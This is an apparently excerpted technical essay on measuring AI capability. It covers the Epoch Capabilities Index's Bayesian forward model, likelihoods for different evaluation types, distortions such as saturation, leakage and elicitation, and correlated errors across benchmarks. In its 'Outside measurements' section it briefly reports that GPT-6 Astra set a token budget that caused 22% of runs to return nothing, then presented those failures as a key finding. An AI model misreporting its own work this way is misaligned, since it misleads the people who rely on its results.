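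A capability level makes the target a yes-or-no question. In its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) considered it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research and development. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) asked, among other things, whether using the model would "dramatically" accelerate Anthropic's AI research. METR had access to the model for 10 business days and tested it on five tasks, but did not try to verify compliance with Anthropic's own thresholds. A yes-or-no target suits a decision, but the answer depends heavily on the wording. Two evaluators who agreed that a model doubled the pace of research could still disagree about whether that was dramatic.

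### Outside measurements

Hong tested six models on Epoch's own work in November 2026, and none met the standard for employees. Epoch had published a similar test in October, with 11 tasks in five areas, from graphic design to research design. In the October test, each of the six models got its own workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new hire, but only one attempt per task and no human help (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 23 October 2026).

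The top-scoring models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the items on the marking scheme, but Hong and colleagues would have rejected their work on every task or sent it back for revision. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget (the amount of text a model may produce) so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models under test. The same outputs therefore score 65% if the target is the average quality of the work, and zero if it is the share of tasks that pass.

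That month, Epoch's index put GPT-6 Astra at 169 and Fable 5.1 at 166, while the two were roughly tied on Epoch's tasks. With only 11 tasks, this result doesn't show how much the three-point gap matters, if at all. Hong and colleagues had also removed a chart-making task from the set because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. Removing it made sense for Epoch, which now partly automates that step, but it means that an outside measurement can also change in response to the models.

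The Remote Labor Index has more tasks, with 240 freelance projects. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human judges found Claude Fable 5's work at least as good as a paid professional's on 15.8% of projects. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%, about five projects fewer. When the benchmark was released, the best agent scored 2.5%.

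Part of that rise may come from elicitation, because the newer models also had stronger supporting software. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, they worked on a virtual computer with over 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours of computing time per project, and a second agent criticised each draft as a demanding client would. Separating the effect of this setup from that of the models themselves would require running an older model in the new setup.

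METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that measured how well people performed with AI, rather than how well AI performed alone. Bravansky and Mahamud randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6 and gave each person eight hours of active working time for the same task, making a fine-tuning script (a program that gives a model further training) run faster. Participants with Fable 5 reached the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, which is 1.8 times as fast.

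Comparing two models avoids a problem that spoiled an earlier trial. METR first found that AI tools from early 2025 made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that many developers declined to take part in the follow-up because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably made the measured speed-up too low. Everyone in the new pilot had AI, but the result therefore shows only how the models compare with each other, not with people working without AI.

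A single comparison also provides very little calibration. If an index put Fable 5 ten points above Opus 4.6, the pilot would imply a speed-up of about 6% per point, but there would be no second comparison to check that figure against. Another trial might also give a quite different result. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis of the first developer trial, assumes that effects vary between trials as much as they do in medicine and economics. On that assumption, the 95% credible interval for a repeat is −55% to +193%, which includes both large speed-ups and large slowdowns.

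*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026) provides another outside measurement. Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work either with help from AI models or with only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% (about four people) completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% (about five) in the internet-only group. The difference was not statistically significant.

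So few people finished that nearly everyone was at the bottom of the scale, roughly the opposite of saturation. By a standard power calculation, AI would have had to raise the completion rate above 20% to give the trial an 80% chance of a significant result. The individual tasks were more informative. In a Bayesian analysis of all of them together, the success rate on a typical task was an estimated 1.4 times as high with AI as without it (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect of mid-2025 models on novices, but it can't distinguish a moderate benefit from none.

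Some measurements that look like outside anchors rely on benchmarks themselves. METR spent 11 weeks examining AI research at Anthropic, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. But Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Using this estimate to anchor a benchmark index would be partly circular. Outsiders also can't fully check the assessment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it relied on most heavily.

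### Calibrating with a handful of anchors

These studies provide outside measurements for perhaps a couple of dozen models, but they measure different outcomes. Fable 5 has a freelance score and a speed-up relative to Opus 4.6. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have results on Epoch's tasks. The biology trial used models several generations older. Each outcome, such as the share of projects accepted or the speed-up in coding, needs its own curve, and each curve has only a few points.

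The rule of thumb from the sea-level discussion, an interval of about two standard deviations of scatter either side, assumes plenty of calibration cases. With only a few, the interval has to be much wider. Suppose only three models have a measured outcome, at 160, 165 and 170 on the index, and someone fits a straight line to predict the outcome for a new model at 174. Three points give almost no information about the scatter, and 174 lies outside their range, so the standard 95% interval is about 22 times the estimated scatter either side. A Bayesian model with an informative prior for the scatter can give a narrower interval, but then most of the precision comes from the prior. Anyone who reports such an interval should also show how it changes with a different prior.

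The anchors also contain errors. Cahill and colleagues could treat their surveyed elevations as exact because the survey error was tiny compared with the scatter in the shells. A rubric score from 11 tasks or a speed-up from one script is far less certain, so it is safer to treat each as another proxy, with its own forward model and error, than as the true value.

With so few anchors, a latent index is still the best available target for comparing many models over several years. For a decision about a particular use, I would choose the outcome itself as the target, even if its interval is very wide, and use the index as one of its proxies.

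### Writing the target down

Whichever kind of target evaluators choose, they should write it down before looking at the scores. Four details matter most.

1. The task domain. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that Astra led Fable 5.1 by two points on Epoch's overall index but trailed it by three on the software version. "More capable" has no single answer for these two models.
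2. The conditions of use. Some models lose marks on GDPx because their safety filters block tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. Kan and colleagues publish a second leaderboard without those domains and with more partial credit, and consider either one defensible. The first is closer to what a customer gets, the second to what the model could do without the filters. The conditions should also say who uses the model and how much help it gets.
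3. The elicitation. In Epoch AI's data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 36% on the mock competition exam by default and 78% with a budget of 32,000 tokens for reasoning. Its index value rose from 138.1 to 142.5.
4. The date. Lee gave GPT-6 Astra an index value of 166, and by late October Epoch's figure for it was 169. An index value can change as new results come in or the method changes, so a calibration needs a dated copy of the index.

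A complete target might be "the probability that GPT-6.2 Astra, as available to the public on 1 December 2026, with its own workspace, one attempt and no human help, produces a chart that Epoch would publish without changes". A result from a run with ten attempts would still be useful evidence about this target, but the forward model would need a term for the effect of the nine extra attempts.

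## Modelling how each evaluation responds to capability

A forward model for a benchmark needs to specify the average score at each level of capability and how far real scores scatter around that average. The Epoch Capabilities Index has both, which makes it the closest working counterpart in AI to the sea-level transfer function. Epoch AI has no models of known capability to calibrate against, so it estimates the benchmark curves and the models' capabilities together from the scores alone.

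### The Epoch Capabilities Index in full

The average, m, comes from the logistic curve with capability C, difficulty D and slope α:

m = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Actual scores follow a beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1:

score ~ Beta(mκ, (1 − m)κ), with κ = (1 − 4σ²) / (4σ²)

The sign ~ means "has the distribution". The noise parameter σ is the standard deviation of scores where the expected score is 50%, and each benchmark has its own. A beta distribution of this form has variance m(1 − m) / (κ + 1), and κ + 1 equals 1 / (4σ²), so the standard deviation at any expected score is

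2σ√(m(1 − m))

If σ is 0.05, scores scatter by 5 percentage points in the middle of the curve, by 3 points around 90% and by 1 point around 99%.

The average of N independent pass-or-fail questions has variance m(1 − m) / N. At m = 0.5, a benchmark with noise σ is therefore as noisy as a test with 1 / (4σ²) such questions, which is 100 questions for σ = 0.05 and only 25 for σ = 0.1. Even a benchmark with a thousand questions can be that noisy, because testers use different setups and some models are unusually good at one subject. Adding questions wouldn't reduce this scatter.

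Epoch AI fits the model on a raw scale with these priors:

- C and D ~ Uniform(−50, 50)
- α ~ LogNormal(0, τ₁), with τ₁ ~ LogNormal(ln 0.5, 0.5)
- σ ~ LogNormal(ln σ₀, τ₂), cut off at 0.5, with σ₀ ~ LogNormal(ln 0.1, 0.5) and τ₂ ~ LogNormal(ln 0.5, 0.5)

The logarithm of a lognormal quantity follows a bell curve, so the quantity itself is always positive. The priors for capability and difficulty are flat and very wide. The priors for slope and noise are hierarchical: the model uses all the benchmarks to estimate how much slopes vary and how noisy a benchmark usually is. A new benchmark with only five scores therefore gets a fairly typical slope until its own results outweigh the others. The cut-off at 0.5 keeps κ positive.

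These priors don't settle where zero is or how big a unit is. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore requires the difficulties to add up to zero, which fixes the location, and the slopes to multiply to one, which fixes the scale. It then converts each posterior draw, meaning one complete set of plausible values, to the published scale:

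index value = 130 + 20 × (C − C_Sonnet) / (C_GPT-5 − C_Sonnet)

This fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 in every draw, so neither score has any uncertainty, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to those two. The distance between the two is still uncertain on the raw scale. A 5% uncertainty in that distance would alone add about 1.2 points to the uncertainty of a model at 174, and it would move every model near 174 in the same direction.

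The published figure is the posterior mean, with a 90% credible interval. A beta distribution cannot produce exactly 0 or 1, so Epoch AI replaces those scores with 0.001 and 0.999. It also leaves out any model with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%. The fit does not use release dates, developers or computing power.

The index grew out of the December 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues, who used the same logistic curve but a simpler fit. They chose the parameters that minimised the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. They fixed the scale by setting the slope of one benchmark, the common-sense test WinoGrande, to 1 and its difficulty to 0. The Bayesian version improves on two weaknesses of this approach. First, least squares gives a 5-point miss the same weight at 95% as at 50%, although scores normally scatter much less near the top.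 Second, the paper's error bars show how far a parameter can move before the fit gets 5% worse, so they have no stated probability of containing the true value.

Ho and colleagues also checked their capability estimates against METR's time horizons, the length of task a model can complete. They fitted a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models and kept the rest for validation. The line accounted for 85% of the variance (R² = 0.85), compared with a median R² of 0.62 for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data. Six of those benchmarks had a higher R² than the combined estimate, but on at most 13 models each.

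### How precisely one score locates capability

Ho and colleagues suspected that their fit overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most models scored near zero on them, where the curve is almost flat. Scores in this flat region also provide less information about a model's capability.

The logistic curve rises by αm(1 − m) per point of capability. Dividing the scatter of the scores by this rate gives the error in capability:

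error in C ≈ 2σ√(m(1 − m)) / (αm(1 − m)) = 2σ / (α√(m(1 − m)))

With σ = 0.05 and Epoch AI's slopes for ARC-AGI and WeirdML, the errors are:

| Expected score | Scatter of scores (percentage points) | Error in capability, ARC-AGI | Error in capability, WeirdML |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 3.0 | 1.6 | 4.2 |
| 97% | 1.7 | 2.8 | 7.3 |
| 99% | 1.0 | 4.8 | 12.6 |

Scores scatter less near the ceiling and near 0%, but the curve flattens faster than the scatter shrinks, so the error in the capability estimate grows.

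A saturated benchmark stops separating models. ARC Prize's *Results*, a table from the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI tests, lists GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 and three versions of Gemini 4 all at 98.5% on the first ARC-AGI test. On Epoch AI's curve, that score corresponds to a capability of about 165, give or take 4. The same five models still differ on the harder ARC-AGI-2, where they score between 91.3% and 95.8%.

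The formula understates the uncertainty at extreme scores because it treats the error as symmetrical. For example, a score of 99% on ARC-AGI could be off by one percentage point. If the expected score is 98%, the model is about 3 points lower on the capability scale than the 99% score implies, but if it is 100%, the curve puts no upper limit on the model's capability. A near-perfect score therefore gives a lower bound on capability, and a score near zero gives an upper bound.

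The shrinking scatter is also an assumption. Noise from broken questions or inconsistent setups may not shrink near the ceiling. If the scatter stayed at 5 points, the error at 97% on ARC-AGI would be about 8 points instead of 2.8.

### Likelihoods for other kinds of evidence

Other evaluations need different distributions, but each distribution must give the probability of the observed result at every value of C. This probability, as a function of C, is the *likelihood*.

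When the result of every question is available, each one can have its own difficulty d and slope a:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − d)))

The likelihood of a test result is the product of P(pass) for each question the model passed and 1 − P(pass) for each one it failed. Unlike an average, this takes account of which questions the model passed. Suppose the slope is 0.1 and we compare capabilities of 140 and 150. Passing a question of difficulty 160 is 2.3 times as probable at 150 as at 140, but passing one of difficulty 130 is only 1.2 times as probable. Failing the easier question would be much more informative than passing it, since failure is 2.3 times as probable at 140 as at 150.

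Evaluators can save money by asking the questions that are most informative about the model being tested. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, tested seven small open models this way and needed only 4% to 27% of the questions to reach a standard error comparable to that of the full benchmark. This adaptive method works only if the question difficulties are already well calibrated.

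#### A few runs of expensive tasks

One agent task can cost hundreds of dollars to run, so evaluators often have only a handful of runs. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, addresses this by modelling runs as nested within tasks, tasks within subdomains such as a particular kind of coding, and subdomains within domains. Its models use partial pooling, which pulls each group's estimate towards the average of related groups, most strongly where the group has few results.

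In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a success rate of about 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. Averaging over all the questions gives about 78%, because most of them were reasoning questions. The hierarchical model puts overall performance midway between the two domains. Equal weighting is also a choice, but it doesn't depend on how many questions each domain has.

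Partial pooling gives stable estimates from fewer than 20 results, though some of that stability comes from the prior. In the Claude example, the prior for the spread between domains has a scale of 0.1 in log-odds, or about 2.5 percentage points near the middle of the range. The example had thousands of answers, enough to override this prior, but with only ten per domain the two estimates would end up close together whatever the model's real strengths. Refitting with a wider prior is worthwhile when samples are small.

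Luettgau and colleagues also treat two models as equivalent if one's interval lies entirely inside the other's. This rule is risky with little data, because a very wide interval can contain almost any other.

Repeated runs of the same task raise another problem. On GAIA, a suite of 165 agent tasks, the models tended to pass a given task every time or fail it every time. An ordinary binomial model treats ten runs of one task as ten independent pieces of evidence. The *beta-binomial* gives each task its own success rate, θ:

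successes ~ Binomial(n, θ), with θ ~ Beta(mφ, (1 − m)φ)

A small φ pushes most success rates towards 0 or 1. Luettgau and colleagues found that this model had better predictive accuracy on GAIA than the plain binomial. The model becomes a likelihood for capability if m follows the logistic curve.

The beta-binomial also helps in planning how many tasks to run and how often to repeat each one. If each task is run R times, the variance of the average is 1 + (R − 1) / (φ + 1) times what it would be if the runs were independent. With φ = 0.1, running 20 tasks ten times each gives about as much information as 22 independent runs. Running 100 tasks twice each also takes 200 runs, but gives about as much information as 105 independent runs.

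If all one has is a count of successes, a simpler calculation can do surprisingly well. Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, start from a prior success rate p₀ and give it the weight of two observations:

estimate = (2p₀ + successes) / (2 + runs)

Seven successes in ten runs with p₀ = 0.5 give an estimate of 67%, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points. The researchers tested the method on 79 pairings of an AI system with a benchmark. As the number of observed outcomes rose from 0 to 31, the average gap between predicted and actual success rates fell from 24 percentage points to 6. Their p₀, derived from almost 18 million public results, did no better overall on these pairings than assuming 50%. The formula treats all outcomes as interchangeable, so it would count ten runs of one task as ten separate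 tasks.

#### Trials and expert ratings

A human-uplift trial produces an estimated effect y with a standard error SE. For ratios such as a speed-up, it is easiest to work with logarithms:

y ~ Normal(h(C), SE² + τ²)

Here h(C) is the average effect expected from a model of capability C, and τ is how much true effects vary between trials with different participants and tasks. The 1.4-fold success rate from the biology trial with novices is an effect of 0.34 on the log scale, with a standard error of about 0.32. Suppose one capability level predicts a ratio of 1.2 and a higher one predicts 2.0. The result is about 1.6 times as probable at the lower level if τ is 0, and only 1.3 times if τ is 0.3, so a trial like this barely changes a capability estimate.

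An expert rating has an order but no natural units. Moving from "reject" to "revise" may take much less capability than moving from "revise" to "publish". An ordered logistic model gives each boundary its own position:

P(rating at least k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(λ(C − c_k) + b)))

When a model's capability is c_k, a rater of average strictness gives its work a rating of k or higher half the time. The slope is λ, and b is each rater's leniency. With λ = 0.2 and boundaries at 160 for "revise" and 180 for "publish", an average rater would reject 27% of the work from a model with capability 165, ask for revisions to 68% and publish 5%. A strict rater with b = −1 would reject half of it. If each model has a different rater, we cannot tell a weak model from a strict rater, so at least some raters have to mark the same work.

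### Terms for known distortions

The plain logistic curve runs from 0% to 100% and assumes that nothing except capability shifts the score. An extended version includes four common distortions:

expected score = qr + (1 − q) × [g + (u − g) / (1 + e^(−α(C − D − e₀)))]

g is the floor from guessing, and u is the ceiling that faulty questions impose. q is the share of questions the model met in training, and r is its score on those questions. e₀ is the shortfall from weak elicitation, in points of capability. When g, q and e₀ are 0 and u is 1, this reduces to Epoch AI's curve.

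#### Floors, ceilings and leaked questions

Ho and colleagues mention in a footnote that random guessing gives 25% on four-option questions and that errors in a benchmark can keep scores below 100%, although their main model ignores both. On a four-option test with ARC-AGI's slope, the curve without a floor places an AI model that scores 40% about 2 points below the benchmark's difficulty. With a floor of 25%, a score of 40% is only a fifth of the way from guessing to a perfect score, which places the AI model nearly 7 points below. The floor also changes the meaning of the difficulty D, which becomes the capability at which the score is halfway between floor and ceiling.

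The ceiling matters most for the strongest models. Five of them share a score of 98.5% on ARC-AGI, which implies a capability of 165 if the ceiling is 100%, 171 if 1% of the questions are faulty, and 178 if 1.4% are. Claude Fable 5.2's overall index value of 174 lies within that range, so a few faulty questions could account for its apparently low result on this test. The identical scores are consistent with a ceiling below 100% but don't prove it. Someone would have to check the questions that all five models failed.

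Leaked test material raises scores at any level of capability. A model that would score 60% on unseen ARC-AGI questions will score 64% if it has memorised the answers to a tenth of the test, which makes it look less than a point more capable. If it has memorised half the answers, it will score 80% and look almost 5 points more capable. We cannot detect the leak from the score alone, because a more capable model would get the same score without it.

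Fresh questions of the same difficulty can reveal how much memorisation inflates a model's score on a public test. If the model scores 70% on the public test and 60% on the fresh one, the inflation is about 10 points. The model could have memorised a quarter of the answers perfectly or half of them imperfectly, but the correction is the same. The fresh questions must match the old ones in difficulty, which is hard to check without an older model that had seen neither set.

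#### Weak elicitation

ARC-AGI-3 puts models into unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions and measures how efficiently they play compared with people. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes ARC Prize figures showing that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one. In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted setup preserves its reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains.

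The gap of 30 percentage points shows that the shortfall is large, but it doesn't translate into a definite number of capability points. The elicitation term is the difference in log-odds, ln(score / (1 − score)), divided by the slope, and the log-odds are 0.9 for a score of 70.3% and infinite for 100%.

Results for the earlier GPT-6 Astra show how badly the ceiling distorts the estimate. At maximum reasoning effort, it scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 98.6% with the adapter, a difference of 3.7 in log-odds. At the "high" effort setting, it scored 54.8% and 99.9%, a difference of 6.7. Most of the increase from 3.7 to 6.7 comes from the 1.3-point gap between the adapter scores of 98.6% and 99.9%. The setup still clearly mattered more than the reasoning effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the adapter run scored 96.7% with no reasoning at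 all.

A weaker model gives a cleaner measurement of an elicitation effect when its scores are well below the ceiling, but it is unsafe to apply the resulting correction to a newer model. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games, a difference of 1.4 in log-odds, once it could retain its reasoning and condense old context. Applying that correction to GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% would predict about 87% with the adapter, but it scored 98.6%. Some of the gap may arise because the games and settings were not identical, or because an efficiency score may not follow a logistic curve closely.

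ARC Prize and OpenAI disagreed over which setup should count. OpenAI argued that a benchmark always tests the software around a model as well as the model itself. ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports. A forward model can use both scores. If the target is what a customer can get from the model, e₀ is zero for the adapter and positive for the standard setup. If the target is performance under identical conditions, the standard setup is the reference and the forward model includes a bonus for the adapter.

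#### The wording of questions

Even the phrasing of a prompt can bias a score. Jo and Wilson ran seven open models on eight tasks and compared each model's accuracy on the original wording with its average accuracy over many reworded versions. In 38 of the 56 comparisons, accuracy on the original wording differed systematically from the average, by up to 15 percentage points in either direction. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini were less sensitive, but the bias still reached 8 percentage points. In the middle of the curve, an 8-point difference in accuracy corresponds to about 1.5 points of capability on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope and about 4 on one with WeirdML's.

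Adding more questions in the same style would not remove this bias. Jo and Wilson prove that if a benchmark's phrasings are related to one another, its scores cannot separate true accuracy from the effect of wording. Raising one and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Averaging over rewordings solves the problem if the rewordings are typical of how people would naturally ask.

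The bias also had no consistent direction across models. On a rhyming task, for example, the original wording made one model look worse and two others look better. Adjusting the benchmark's difficulty can't correct for this, because the adjustment would be the same for every model. The forward model needs a separate wording term for each pair of model and benchmark. Where nobody has tested rewordings, it also needs a larger σ to cover the unknown effect of wording.

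The table matches each kind of evaluation with a likelihood, its main distortion and the data needed to estimate that distortion.

| Evaluation | Likelihood | Main distortion | Data needed to estimate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark average | Beta distribution around a logistic curve | Faulty questions and leaked test material | An audit of the questions every strong model fails, and fresh questions of matched difficulty |
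| Single questions | Pass or fail, with a difficulty and slope for each question | Guessing and wording | The number of answer options, and several rewordings of each question |
| Agent tasks with few runs | Beta-binomial, with tasks nested in domains | Weak elicitation | The same model on two or more setups, with scores well below the ceiling |
| Human-uplift trial | Normal distribution around an expected effect | Participants' skill and experience with AI | Repeat trials with different groups of people |
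| Expert rating | Ordered logistic | Strictness of the rater | Several raters marking the same work |

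## Combining evaluations that disagree

The sea-level model combines shells and isotopes by multiplying their likelihoods. The same method works for AI evaluations if their errors are independent given the capability. If the errors are not independent, the combined estimate can be wrong and also look more precise than any single evaluation.

The example in this section is invented, except for Epoch AI's published curves for ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) and WeirdML (slope 0.08). Both benchmarks have a difficulty of 145.4. An imaginary new model scores 72% on ARC-AGI and 49% on WeirdML. The prior for its capability is flat, and both benchmarks have a noise parameter of 0.10, the value on which Epoch AI centres its prior for a typical benchmark.

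### Two benchmarks five points apart

Inverting the two curves gives

ARC-AGI: 145.4 + ln(0.72 / 0.28) / 0.21 = 149.9

WeirdML: 145.4 + ln(0.49 / 0.51) / 0.08 = 144.9

By the error formula for a single score, the standard deviations are 2.1 and 5.0 points.

These two benchmarks don't conflict, even though five points is a lot on this scale. In Lee's comparison, only two points separated GPT-6 Astra from Claude Fable 5.1. The difference between two independent readings has a larger error than either reading, here √(2.1² + 5.0²) = 5.4 points. The five-point gap is therefore 0.9 standard deviations, and chance alone would produce one at least that large about 36% of the time.

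*Precision weighting* combines them by the rule used for the garden thermometers, in which each reading gets a weight of one over its squared error. ARC-AGI gets 0.222 and WeirdML gets 0.040, for a total of 0.262:

estimate = (0.222 × 149.9 + 0.040 × 144.9) / 0.262 = 149.1

error = 1 / √0.262 = 1.95

ARC-AGI has 85% of the weight, so WeirdML moves the estimate by less than a point and barely reduces the error.

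### A work test that disagrees with both

Suppose professionals also grade the model's work on a set of real office tasks, and the result implies a capability of 141 with an error of 3. This assumes the test is already on the same scale as the benchmarks, which would be hard to achieve in practice. Conflicts like this one do occur, as Hong's results for the two leading models show.

If all three errors are independent, the work test gets a weight of 1/3², or 0.111:

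estimate = (0.262 × 149.1 + 0.111 × 141) / 0.373 = 146.7

error = 1 / √0.373 = 1.6

The 90% interval ran from 145.9 to 152.3 with the benchmarks alone, and runs from 144.0 to 149.4 with the work test added. It narrowed even though the work test's reading is eight points below the old estimate, and the new interval excludes both that reading and ARC-AGI's. As with the thermometers, disagreement between the readings cannot widen the interval.

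Earth scientists who compare proxies by eye are less likely to make this mistake. Bowen and colleagues describe the usual practice as cross-checking, where a match between two reconstructions raises confidence and a mismatch prompts further investigation. With a formula that multiplies likelihoods, a mismatch prompts no investigation unless someone adds a check for it.

### Letting the benchmarks share an error

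Perhaps both benchmarks overrate this model for the same reason. A shared error, s, can represent that possibility:

ARC-AGI reading = C + s + e₁

WeirdML reading = C + s + e₂

work-test reading = C + e₃

C is the capability, and e₁, e₂ and e₃ are the separate errors, with standard deviations of 2.1, 5.0 and 3. The shared error has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 4. The calculation has three steps.

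1. Combine the benchmarks as before. The result is still 149.1 with an error of 1.95, because s moves both readings equally and leaves their relative weights alone. But it now estimates C + s rather than C.
2. Add the uncertainty about s. Variances add, so the variance is 1.95² + 4² = 19.8, and the benchmarks' joint error as a measure of C is 4.5.
3. Combine this with the work test. The benchmarks get a weight of 1/19.8, or 0.050, and the work test keeps its 0.111. The estimate is 143.5, with an error of 2.5.

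The benchmarks' share of the weight has fallen from 70% to 31%, and the 90% interval is now 139.4 to 147.6. In the same calculation, the error common to both benchmarks is estimated at about 4.5 points, which accounts for more than half of the eight-point gap.

More benchmarks of the same kind would hardly help. If n benchmarks each have a separate error e, the error of their average is

√(e² / n + 4²)

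Only the first term shrinks as n grows. Ten benchmarks as precise as ARC-AGI would have a joint error of 4.06, and a hundred would have 4.01. If we assumed independence, we would calculate 0.67 and 0.21. In the example, adding any number of such benchmarks would reduce the final error only from 2.5 to 2.4, while adding one more work test with an independent error of 3 would reduce it to 1.9.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measures the same effect in averages of several AI models' answers to questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. In one comparison, averaging 15 models would have cut the bias by a factor of 3.9 if their errors had been independent, but it did not cut the bias at all. In the best of the four comparisons, averaging cut the bias by a factor of 1.65, where independent errors would have given 2.83. The models were wrong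 about the same questions in the same direction. Removing the questions with suspect answer keys changed the average error by only about 5%, so mistakes in the answer key were not the main reason for the shared errors.

### Where shared errors come from

Training data is the most obvious source of error shared across benchmarks. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) considers two explanations for why scores on different benchmarks rise together. There may be a single underlying ability, or companies may obtain training data for every domain at once. If that data resembles benchmark questions more than office work, every benchmark will overrate the model. The effect can vary by developer. Epoch AI's FAQ cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, optimise for benchmarks more aggressively than others.

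Evaluations with similar formats can also share errors. Most coding benchmarks grade solutions with automatic tests, and code can pass the tests and still be unfit to use. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four open-source maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written code changes without knowing who or what had written them. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. After an adjustment for the maintainers' strictness, the automatic pass rate averaged 24 percentage points higher than the maintainers' acceptance rate. METR doesn't treat this gap as a limit on capability, because the agents couldn't revise their work after feedback. A second benchmark with the same kind of tests would probably have a similar gap, so its agreement with the first would add little evidence.

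Many benchmarks now use another AI model to mark the answers, and these judges make correlated mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models' errors overlap more when the models come from the same developer or are individually more accurate. The study of numerical estimates found no clear effect of model family, so the developer's influence may depend on the task. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that the strongest judges share errors even across companies, so using judges from several companies is not enough to make their errors independent. It also finds that a mix of stronger and weaker judges provides more independent evidence than the strongest judges alone.

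The test harness, the software that runs a model through an evaluation, can raise or lower scores. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing the software around the agent moved SWE-bench Verified results by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The services that host open models also cut answers short or return errors. Epoch AI counted these as failures when it compared hosts, and the services had more trouble with newer models. A tester who ran ten benchmarks through one faulty service would underrate a new model on all ten.

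A laboratory's priorities can make its models relatively strong on some benchmarks and relatively weak on others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* split benchmark scores into statistical components and found one large component, on which every benchmark counted positively, and a much smaller second one. Models that scored high on the second were relatively good at agent tasks and relatively poor at vision and the hardest mathematics, and the top five were all Anthropic's. The second component was only borderline significant, but it matches what Anthropic is known for working on. An index with many agent tasks would tend to overrate all of Anthropic's models.

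### Whether Epoch's intervals are too narrow

Epoch AI's likelihood has a noise parameter for each benchmark but no error term shared by several benchmarks, so it treats a model's scores as independent given the model's capability and the benchmark curves. Whether this makes the published intervals too narrow depends on how many benchmarks a shared error affects.

An error that raises every model's score by the same number of points does not affect comparisons, because it raises the scores of the two reference models too.

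An error that affects one model on a group of related benchmarks makes the interval too narrow. Suppose a model has 20 scores, each with a standard error of 3 points. If the errors are independent, their average has a standard error of 0.67. Now suppose the scores come in four groups of five, and the scores in each group share an error with a standard deviation of 2 points, which accounts for 4/9 of each score's error variance. The scatter on each benchmark stays the same, so the estimated noise parameters would hardly change. But the average now has a standard error of 1.12, so the interval should be two thirds wider. Widening the errors that much would lower Epoch's 99% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1 to about 92%, and its 72% for Astra against Claude Opus 5.5 to about 64%.

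Group errors of this kind should be detectable by fitting the index and checking whether a model that beats its predicted score on one software benchmark also beats it on the others. The raw correlations between benchmarks aren't enough to show this, because capability itself makes scores rise together. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between categories. Either shared errors or real differences in ability could cause that gap. But in the breakdown into components, everything after the first looked like noise except the borderline second component, so group errors are probably modest in Epoch's data.

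The breakdown cannot detect an error that affects one model on every benchmark, because the fit would count the error as capability and all the scores would match their predictions. Epoch AI similarly acknowledged, when comparing its own results on a set of graduate-level science questions with developers' figures, that its standard errors would not capture systematic biases in its own evaluation method.

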